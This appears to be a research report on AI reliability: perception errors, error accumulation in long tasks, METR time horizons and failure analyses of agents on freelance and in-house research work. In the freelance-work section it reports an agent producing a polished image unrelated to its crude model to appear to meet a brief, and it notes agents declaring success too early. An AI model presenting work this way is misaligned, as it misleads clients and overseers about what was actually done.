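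In the smallest open models, however, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's output whether the circles overlapped and how often the lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. "Blind" was therefore too strong a word, because the information had reached the language model, which failed to turn it into the right answer. Datta and colleagues found something similar with letter counts.

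Some newer models have almost solved this test but still make many errors on other simple visual tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team reports about 97% for three of its Qwen3.5 models, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. But the same Qwen models scored no more than 45% on BabyVision, a newer set of simple visual tasks. The best BabyVision score in an Alibaba Cloud table of larger models from early 2026 was 52.3%. People score nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

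### Clicking the right control

An agent that works from screenshots has to find the right button and give the coordinates to click. Estimates of how often this causes failures differ widely. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, analysed wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro on web pages and attributed 78% of them to failures to locate the right control. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, also from 2026, attributes only 11.9% of agents' failures to misidentifying or mislocating a control, and about two thirds to poor planning, not knowing the software and declaring success too early.

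The two figures come from very different tests. Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about single moments in a task, often with wrong options that were close to the right answer, and removed questions that were too easy. Such questions give a model little opportunity to plan badly or stop too early. Gemini itself labeled the errors, and people checked 100 of the labels across all five of the benchmark's subject areas. The 11.9% comes from agents carrying out whole tasks, which is closer to real work but still not deployment.

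A share of failures also isn't a failure rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65.5% of the web questions wrong, so if the analysed errors were typical, it mislocated a control on about

0.655 × 0.78 = 51%

of them. An agent that failed 20% of its tasks, with 11.9% of those failures due to mislocated controls, would lose only about 2% of tasks that way.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a perceptual error. Suppose an agent sees the "Save" button but clicks just below it. *CUADebug* (2026) calls this a "grounding" error, meaning the agent targeted the wrong place, and reserves "perception" for misunderstanding what is on the screen. *OSReward* (2026) calls it an "action" error. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), 90.2% of failures in the ordinary computer-use setting involved not matching the user's description or reference picture to the right item on a website. GPT-6 Luna sorted these failures, and a person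 decided the unclear cases. Such mismatches may not be perceptual, because an agent could see every item clearly and still misjudge which one the user meant.

The low figure is more plausible for ordinary software. Designers label buttons and put space around them, and models do well at simple visual tasks when the shapes are spaced apart. Together AI, a company that hosts models, lists a Qwen model at 84.3% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, up from 63.9%. If few failures come from misjudging where a control is, a model can also be good at desktop work and mediocre at visual puzzles, as Epoch AI's second component suggested.

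More reasoning seems to help more with controls than it did with counting objects. GPT-5.6 Sol got 16% of Gupta and colleagues' web questions right without reasoning and 47% with a lot of reasoning, perhaps because choosing a button partly involves working out what to do next. Reasoning can also make a model use the image less. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tracked how well a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could judge statements about an image at successive stages of its reasoning. Its score fell almost to the level of guessing, while a version trained to keep using the image stayed at around 90%.

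### Charts, maps and diagrams

On a contour map, each line joins points of equal height, and a number printed on the line gives the height. If the inner of two rings around a point is labelled 900 metres and the outer one 890, the ground rises towards the point. A reader who swaps the two numbers will think it falls.

Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, used this to test whether models connect a number with the line it belongs to. They moved each number along its own line, so that the number nearest the point sometimes belonged to the inner ring and sometimes to the outer one. The models had to say whether the point was higher or lower than its surroundings, so guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table gives the same models' scores on the vision prompts of Humanity's First Exam.

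| Model | Inner ring's number nearest | Outer ring's number nearest | First Exam, vision (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% | 21.3% |

GPT-6 Luna did far worse than guessing when the outer ring's number was nearest, so it must usually have taken that number for the inner ring's. Opus 5.5 scored 48%, probably because it made the same mistake about half the time. If it had been guessing, it would not have scored 96% on the other version. Most models made this error even on maps where they had copied out both numbers correctly.

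Two of the researchers got 107 of 108 answers right without knowing which version they had. They are experts, so this doesn't show that most people would find the maps easy.

The awkward placement is common on real maps. In 400 random sections of Japanese terrain, labelled by standard plotting software, the nearest number belonged to a different line at 78% of the points tested. Open models also made the error on weather charts and on scatter plots with named groups. Kawakatsu and colleagues tried line charts too, but excluded them because the effect disappeared when the competing name was removed from the answer options. The problem therefore remains unproven for line charts, one of the most common types of business chart.

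The models rank in nearly the same order in the two right-hand columns of the table, with a correlation of 0.8. This supports claim (a) only modestly within visual work, because four models would agree that well by chance one time in six and the effort settings differed between the tests.

Perception matters less once a question requires more than looking something up. *DataVista* (2026), which tests understanding of videos that present data, manually classified 120 randomly chosen wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It attributed 47.5% to perception, 42.5% to reasoning (mostly poor judgement of evidence) and 10% to not following the question. Random sampling and human classification make these shares more trustworthy than ones assigned by a model, though with 120 answers the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

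Models aren't always worse at counting than at other tasks. On the 250 scientific figures in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 81.0% of all questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on counting than overall.

The share of errors that come from perception depends partly on what else can go wrong. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models hard mathematical questions about drawings of numbered circles joined by lines, which look a little like wiring diagrams. One question was how many different routes connect two corners. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 144 errors when it worked in words. It had copied the drawing perfectly in 115 of these cases, and it still got the other 29 wrong when Liu supplied the drawing as text. Better perception alone would probably have fixed very few of these errors.

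When the model could write programs and had an exact text description, it answered 57 of 60 questions correctly on much larger drawings. When it worked from pictures instead, misreading them became the main reason it failed. It missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines in a single look. As models get better at calculation, perception can therefore cause a growing share of their errors even if it doesn't get worse.

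### Documents and medical images

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same questions presented as ordinary text and as images of that text. The drop in score with images ranged from 31 percentage points for one open model to 0.3 for another. GLM-4.6V, a fairly strong model, lost 2.6 points. Reading clean printed text is therefore a small problem for good models.

A scanned form is harder, because the model must also connect each entry with its field. It might record an issue date written slightly too low as the expiry date. That would be the same kind of error as the one with the contour map, but it is conjecture that models would make it on forms, where boxes and reading order can help them match entries to fields.

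For medical images, the evidence is weaker still. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tests models on questions about tissue samples with and without the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.8% with the images and 35.2% without them. The images helped, but a wrong answer could come from missing a detail or from not knowing what it meant. A test of simple perception, such as counting mugs, could help predict the first kind of error but not the second.

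### When the model doesn't have to look

Most coding and data work uses text. Programs, spreadsheets and databases reach the model as characters, without passing through an image encoder. Visual material often has text behind it too. A web page's code lists its buttons by name, and a chart in a report usually has an underlying table of figures. To check whether a caption overlaps a picture on a slide, an agent can compare their coordinates in the file, which avoids the kind of visual judgement that models got wrong with the two circles.

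Such substitutes help, though how much depends on the share of the task they take over. The Qwen model on Together AI's list scored 90.0% on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, and 94.6% when it could run code. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that adding one sentence giving the heights of the contour lines around the point improved every open model's performance on real terrain maps.

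When no text is available, a second reading can help if it uses a different view of the image. Liu had a model read each of 96 large drawings twice and settle any disagreement by looking at an enlarged crop. When both readings used the upright picture, the model mostly repeated its mistakes and got 57 drawings exactly right. When the second reading used a rotated copy, it got 86 exactly right.

Aids don't always work, though. Kawakatsu and colleagues tried eleven, including instructions, worked examples and a tool that returned the correct value, and none eliminated the error in any open model. Enlarging the area around the point raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the harder version to 99%, but Opus 5.5's to only 81%. Training open models on contour plots mostly removed the error on those plots but not on other kinds of chart. Even an agent that has a better source may not use it if it is confident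 in what it sees.

### Where a perceptual probe is a fair warning

Failure on a simple perception test is a reasonable warning about jobs in which the picture is the only source and the answer depends on small distances or exact counts, such as reading contour maps and scanned plans, counting stock in photographs, or operating software through a remote screen that sends only pixels. Buyers with such jobs should look at the vision score separately. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81.5% on the reasoning and language prompts of Humanity's First Exam but 30.5% on the vision prompts, so its overall score of 49.7% is a poor guide to either kind of work. A low vision score is a reason to test the model on the company's own pictures.

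Errors of simple perception are a weaker warning of unreliability for work with websites and ordinary desktop software, where controls are well spaced and the page's code may be available, and for work with charts that come with their data. In these jobs, whether the agent uses the code or data may matter more than how accurately it perceives the image.

Tests of simple visual perception are nearly irrelevant to programming, contract review and bookkeeping from digital records. A model's failure to count the mugs in a picture is little reason to keep it from working on a company's accounts, provided it reads them from a spreadsheet rather than a photograph.

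## Do small error rates on simple steps make long tasks fail?

An agent preparing a company's accounts may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, copying figures and running formulas. Each step may be easy, but one wrong figure can make the accounts wrong. Even a very low error rate per step could therefore make long tasks fail often.

### The calculation

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. A mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

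pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, cutting an agent's per-step error rate to a tenth lets it do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a small gain on a leaderboard, raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%.

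Using scores from Humanity's First Exam as p underestimates how often models complete long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single attempt, which would give it an 11% chance of completing a 100-step task. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4%, which would give it a 0.1% chance. But Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which probably take far more than 100 steps. One reason is that the exam contains only questions that some model had failed, so most steps in a real job are easier for a model. The other is that the assumptions behind the calculation are too pessimistic.

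### Three ways to get from 37% to 90%

Agents can repair mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong. It then completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it fixed none of its mistakes.

Many steps also don't affect the result. An agent may run a search that finds nothing useful, or open the wrong file and close it again. If only 10 of the 100 steps matter, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰, which is also about 90%.

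Mistakes may also cluster in a few tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of its tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest, perhaps because those involve software it doesn't know. It gets 99% of all steps right and completes 90% of the tasks.

The success rate is the same in all three cases, but the best way to improve it differs. If mistakes are random, retrying a failed task helps. An agent with a 37% chance of success per attempt has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. If the failures are all in tasks with unfamiliar software, retrying achieves almost nothing, and a manager would do better to give those tasks to somebody else.

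Repair also depends on the agent noticing the mistake. Suppose nine in ten mistakes produce an error message and the agent fixes all of those, while the tenth gives no sign that anything went wrong. The agent repairs 90% of its mistakes, but every remaining failure looks like finished work. The agent that wrote 2000 for a $20 charge made this second kind of mistake.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. If an agent enters the wrong exchange rate at step 3 and uses it for the next fifty invoices, those invoices will be wrong too. A later check can't recover a payment sent to the wrong account if the recipient won't return it.

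### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take skilled people from a second to more than 20 hours. The tasks simulate real work, but have clearer instructions and are scored automatically. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Both describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it.

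The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a roughly constant hazard rate. This means that each extra minute of human working time adds the same risk of failure, however long the task already is. It is the same calculation as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. An agent then has a half-life, h, and its chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the 50% horizon. It determines all the other horizons, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the half-life.

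METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of task length, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the same assumption predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but METR estimated little more than one. Both agents therefore seem to fail at short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict from their 50% horizons.

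A more general formula lets the risk change with length:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is a Weibull curve. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, each further minute adds less risk than the one before. GPT-5's two horizons give a k of about 0.67. METR (2026) credits Gus Hamilton with fitting a Weibull curve to its data, and compared how well that curve and several others predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as the one METR normally uses, so these data don't show which of the two is right.

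#### How easy tasks affect the long horizons

METR normally uses a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon and the steepness of the curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Only two numbers define the curve, so its top and bottom can't move separately. METR (2026) warned in January that the 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at very hard tasks.

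Failures on very easy tasks also change the estimates for long ones. The logistic curve puts the success rate on very short tasks close to 100%, but agents occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

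The altered estimates are also much closer to a constant hazard, under which a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours. Much of the apparent conflict with Ord's account may therefore come from a few failures on tasks so short that the number of steps is very unlikely to have caused them. An agent could have a small chance of failing at any task, plus a risk that grows with the task's length. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% to allow for that small chance. METR based the figure loosely on research that found people fail at trivial tasks in 0.5% to 1% of attempts.

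These failures matter most to people who need very high reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, assuming a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, while extending the logistic curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives about half a minute.

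#### How accurate are the horizons?

The horizons of the best agents are very uncertain. Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover newer public models and warn that these models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

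Human working times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. This noise probably makes the best agents' 50% horizons look too long and their 80% horizons too short, which is another reason not to reject a constant hazard based on their ratio alone. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time across model generations changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

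### Length is only part of what makes a task hard

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 to 30 minutes. If mistakes simply accumulated, an agent that succeeds at 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed at 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of 30-minute ones, which take 15 times as long. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need.

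However, the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people because they often write working code in one go. A 30-minute programming task may take an agent hardly more steps than a 2-minute one. Fithian's result is therefore better evidence against a constant risk of failure per minute of human time than against mistakes accumulating from step to step.

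Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR looked at GPT-5's results over six attempts at each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

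GPT-5's failures clustered heavily in particular tasks. Random slips plausibly explain the mixed results, but not most of the tasks it failed every time. Those tasks probably contained something it couldn't do or consistently got wrong. Fewer random slips would have made GPT-5 more dependable on the middle third of tasks, where results were mixed, but would have left most of its other failures in place.

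#### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also provides some evidence from deployment, measuring how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. It also reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. At least at OpenAI, agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task.

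The success rate on shorter tasks is lower than a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in every minute, would predict. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant hazard would put their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, at about 52 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's data, and the ratios imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work.

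For the same models, Naam's extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's. This gap is a reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can do in an ordinary workplace, and METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. But the comparison depends on converting Epoch's capability index into horizons, and the 80% figure is sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the analysis. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate were impossible at any length, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A short 80% horizon could then be due more to the tasks people assign than to accumulating mistakes.

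### Can agents recover from errors?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the most detailed evidence on how agents cope when something goes wrong. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
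| Consistency | whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs | five runs of each task |
| Robustness | whether success survives changed conditions | reworded instructions, tool faults, changed data formats |
| Predictability | whether an agent's confidence matches its success | the agent's rating of its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | how often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | an AI judge's review of its actions |

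Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two simulations of work. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

These tests come closest to measuring how well agents recover from errors when they make tools fail. The researchers introduced failures such as timeouts and login errors with a probability of 20%, then compared accuracy with and without them. Most models lost little or no accuracy. If each tool call failed at that rate and agents never recovered, an agent would get through ten calls only 11% of the time. Agents are evidently good at retrying failed requests or finding another way.

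But a miscounted invoice, unlike a timeout, produces no error message. An agent has to suspect a silent mistake like this before it can repair it. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well agents' confidence separated their successes from their failures. This separation has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The confidence ratings came after the task was over, so they don't show how often agents catch mistakes along the way. Still, an agent that can't tell its bad results from its good ones is unlikely to fix 90% of its silent mistakes.

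Agents were also more sensitive to wording than to broken tools. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered the accuracy of many models, though the newest models generally did somewhat better.

#### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy improved greatly over two years, but their reliability improved only slightly. Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They also found that agents often solved a task on some attempts but not all, so pass^k was well below pass@k.

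The flat overall score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of how the paper measures consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that fails all five attempts at a task gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04, although anyone who needs the task done would prefer it to the one that always fails. The paper reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also score higher because they fail more tasks on every attempt.

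Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score. Another two ninths measure whether the agent takes the same actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. Differences between runs may matter for auditing or budgeting, but they don't make the result wrong. Most models were already close to the maximum for coping with tool faults and changed data formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise.

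The overall score leaves out safety, where newer models did much better. They broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

### Different results from the same model

A model's mistakes can vary from run to run even when the task, instructions and settings stay the same. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, method and test 30 times. The six tests included arithmetic puzzles, short programs and questions that require combining facts, but no simulated jobs. On one test, the best method beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each method once would have nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one win.

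Developers can set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, which should remove chance from its answers. With this setting, the results still varied about as much from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues used the same setting where they could and attribute the remaining variation to technical causes, such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the company's computers are.

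ReasonBENCH also helps test whether mistakes are independent. If a model had good runs and bad runs, its errors would bunch together in the bad ones. But differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. Much more came from the questions and from how particular models or methods did on them. About a quarter remained unexplained, some of which may be chance variation on individual questions. This suggests that mistakes on separate questions are close to independent after accounting for difficulty. Steps in a long task are different because each builds on the results of earlier steps.

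More steps didn't necessarily mean more failures, either. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, scored 0.13 on average when it answered directly. It scored 0.45, with less variation between runs, when it used a method that develops several lines of reasoning at once and keeps the promising ones. This method calls the model many more times, so by the simple calculation it should have had more chances to fail. But another search method, which follows one line of reasoning until it fails and then backs up, scored only 0.09 and cost more than answering directly. Extra steps help when they correct mistakes or offer alternatives, but otherwise they can make things worse.

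### Does accuracy on easy steps predict success on long tasks?

None of these results shows that a model's error rate on simple questions determines how often it completes long tasks. Humanity's First Exam doesn't test agents' work, which Kelly and colleagues leave for later tests. METR's suite includes very short and very long tasks, but the short ones aren't steps of the long ones. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes and still had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so a model can fail some easy tasks and still complete long ones.

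An experiment could measure the link by removing one kind of easy step. Suppose a stocktaking job requires an agent to count the items in 20 photographs, and the agent gets 98% of such counts right when tested separately. Researchers could give it the correct counts as text in half of the runs and have it count for itself in the others. If it completes 60% of the jobs with the counts supplied, the simple calculation predicts

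0.60 × 0.98²⁰ = 40%

when it has to count. A result near 40% would mean that its miscounts were ruining jobs about as often as the calculation says. A result near 60% would mean that it was catching them, that they fell mostly in jobs it would have failed anyway, or that they didn't affect the outcome.

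## What goes wrong when AI does realistic or deployed work?

Another way to test claim (d) is to start with work that AI models got wrong and count how many of the errors resemble miscounting mugs or misreading a riddle. If most do, tests that are easy for people give good warning of unreliability in real work. If most have other causes, a model could pass every easy test and still be unreliable.

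An agent preparing a company's annual accounts could fail in at least five ways. It might make an elementary slip, such as copying a figure wrongly. It might misunderstand the goal and draw up next year's budget instead. It might lack context and include a shop that the company sold in June, because nobody mentioned the sale. It might judge quality poorly and hand over tables that no director can follow. Or it might leave the work unfinished and stop at September. Tests that are easy for people mostly measure slips, although doing the usual job instead of the requested one is similar to giving the familiar answer to an altered puzzle.

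### Freelance work beside a professional's

The Remote Labor Index, a simulation built from real commissions, is one of the few tests of AI on realistic work with a published breakdown of failures. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After checking the samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

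An agent gets the brief and the files. Three reviewers compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The reviewers don't use a detailed checklist, because a design can meet every item and still look amateurish.

The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Agents failed almost everything in 2025, so even careless reviewers would mostly have agreed. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree on

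0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%

of it. The real reviewers probably did much better than that, since an empty file is easy to reject, but the figure can't show whether they would agree on a borderline case. A better sign is that they agreed 57% of the time on which of two agents had done better, or whether they had tied, compared with 33% expected by chance.

In October 2025 the best agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 projects. The models have improved greatly, but they also get more help. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one, and the second agent that criticises its work.

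### Why reviewers rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. A piece of work could have more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
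| Faulty files | 17.6% | an empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | a house that looks different in each view |

Faulty files and inconsistencies look most like elementary slips. They affected at most 32.4% of the work, the figure if no piece had both problems. Reviewers still rejected nearly all of the rest.

But the categories don't separate easy failures from hard ones. Most people can't animate an advertisement or draw a floor plan, so an agent that does these badly hasn't failed at a task that is easy for people. When it delivers a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, though, or two pictures of a house that don't match, it has also missed a fault that almost anyone could see.

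Agents often seem to have failed to check their work. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to verify their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking required looking or listening. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that adding a critic improved the results, though it doesn't report by how much. If a critic built from a similar model can notice a fault, the first agent probably could have noticed it too. This resembles the boat question, where the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it.

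A perceptual probe might therefore predict whether an agent notices that the house has changed, even if it can't predict whether the agent can design one. Nobody has tested this on the freelance projects.

#### What the newer failures look like

The breakdown describes agents that failed more than 97% of the projects. Fable 5.2 fails about 59%, and its failures may have quite different causes. The Center for AI Safety's July update gives examples from newer models but no new breakdown.

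In one example, Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring for a different cut of stone. The ring looks far better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude, which a jeweller would notice sooner than most people would. If this example is typical, the remaining failures are shifting from faults anyone can see to faults only a professional would catch, and tests that people find easy would become less relevant to those failures.

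In another example, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom along with a floor plan. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. It may have misunderstood what the picture was for, or it may have found an easier way to appear to meet the brief, but this doesn't look like a slip. Someone who saw only the picture wouldn't notice the problem.

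The agents' success rate also wasn't lower on projects that took professionals longer, which is hard to explain if accumulated slips caused most of the failures.

### Answers that look right

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes another simulation, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks with outcomes that can be checked. More than 300 industry experts helped create it, and it covers more than 50 industries. UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reposts a newspaper report of the first results, in which GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%. An agent needed a perfect score to pass, so some of the failures may have been small. Newer models have since replaced both.

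Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who worked on the test, was more worried about how agents fail than how often. Liu said they often give an answer that "looks completely plausible but is subtly wrong", which is dangerous in science because somebody may build on it.

That is nearly the opposite of Humanity's First Exam, which kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. Both kinds of failure could still have the same cause. An agent that overlooks one unusual detail in laboratory data will give an answer that would be plausible for ordinary data, just as a model may give the familiar answer to an altered riddle. But an agent that doesn't know enough chemistry will also give plausible wrong answers. Liu's remark is one tester's impression, and it doesn't show which explanation is right.

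### Code that works and code that a project can use

Software maintainers judge code by more than whether it runs. In METR's 2025 experiment with open-source tasks, agents left work unfinished when they omitted tests. Their formatting problems are harder to classify, because the agents may have made careless mistakes or may not have known the project's conventions.

A newer coding test suggests that random slips are no longer the main problem for a leading model, at least on short jobs. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks that use Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, then three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved. Five failures scattered at random over the 63 runs would include all three runs of some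 task only about 0.5% of the time, so something about that task probably caused the model to fail. The test checked whether the code solved each task but did not include a maintainer's review.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The most detailed public figures from deployment cover coding agents used in OpenAI's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

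These success rates are grouped by length and type of task, not by cause of failure, but interviews give some idea of the causes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for careless, low-quality output. Those complaints are mostly about quality, but they don't show that slips were rare, because researchers may not mention a slip they can fix in seconds.

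A test of open-ended research also suggests that judgement is a weak point, although its sample of two papers is very small. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars in credits to investigate them. This work requires choosing which ideas to pursue and when to abandon one, often without a clear sign of success.

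Agents can be useful even if they fail often. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. A failed attempt does little harm if a researcher can recognise it quickly and try something else.

#### What a success rate can leave out

An earlier OpenAI report, from September, shows two problems with such figures. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that the charts excluded uncertain outcomes. If 20 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and half of the other 80 succeeded, the chart would show a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

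Records of how people intervened would show more about the causes of failure than the success rate does. For example, the agent lacked context if a researcher had to explain where a file was, and it made a slip if the researcher had to correct a wrong unit.

#### Slips in real output

An elementary error can undermine AI-generated research mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Schoolchildren make sign errors too, but a reader would have to follow an expert argument to find this one. A few withdrawals also can't show whether models that make more elementary errors on easy questions make more of them in proofs.

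In other deployed work, people have had to spend more time looking for errors. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge* describes a report on eight cases in which agents updated ageing scientific programs. Much of the effort moved from writing code to checking the results. A program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong quantity, and the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right.

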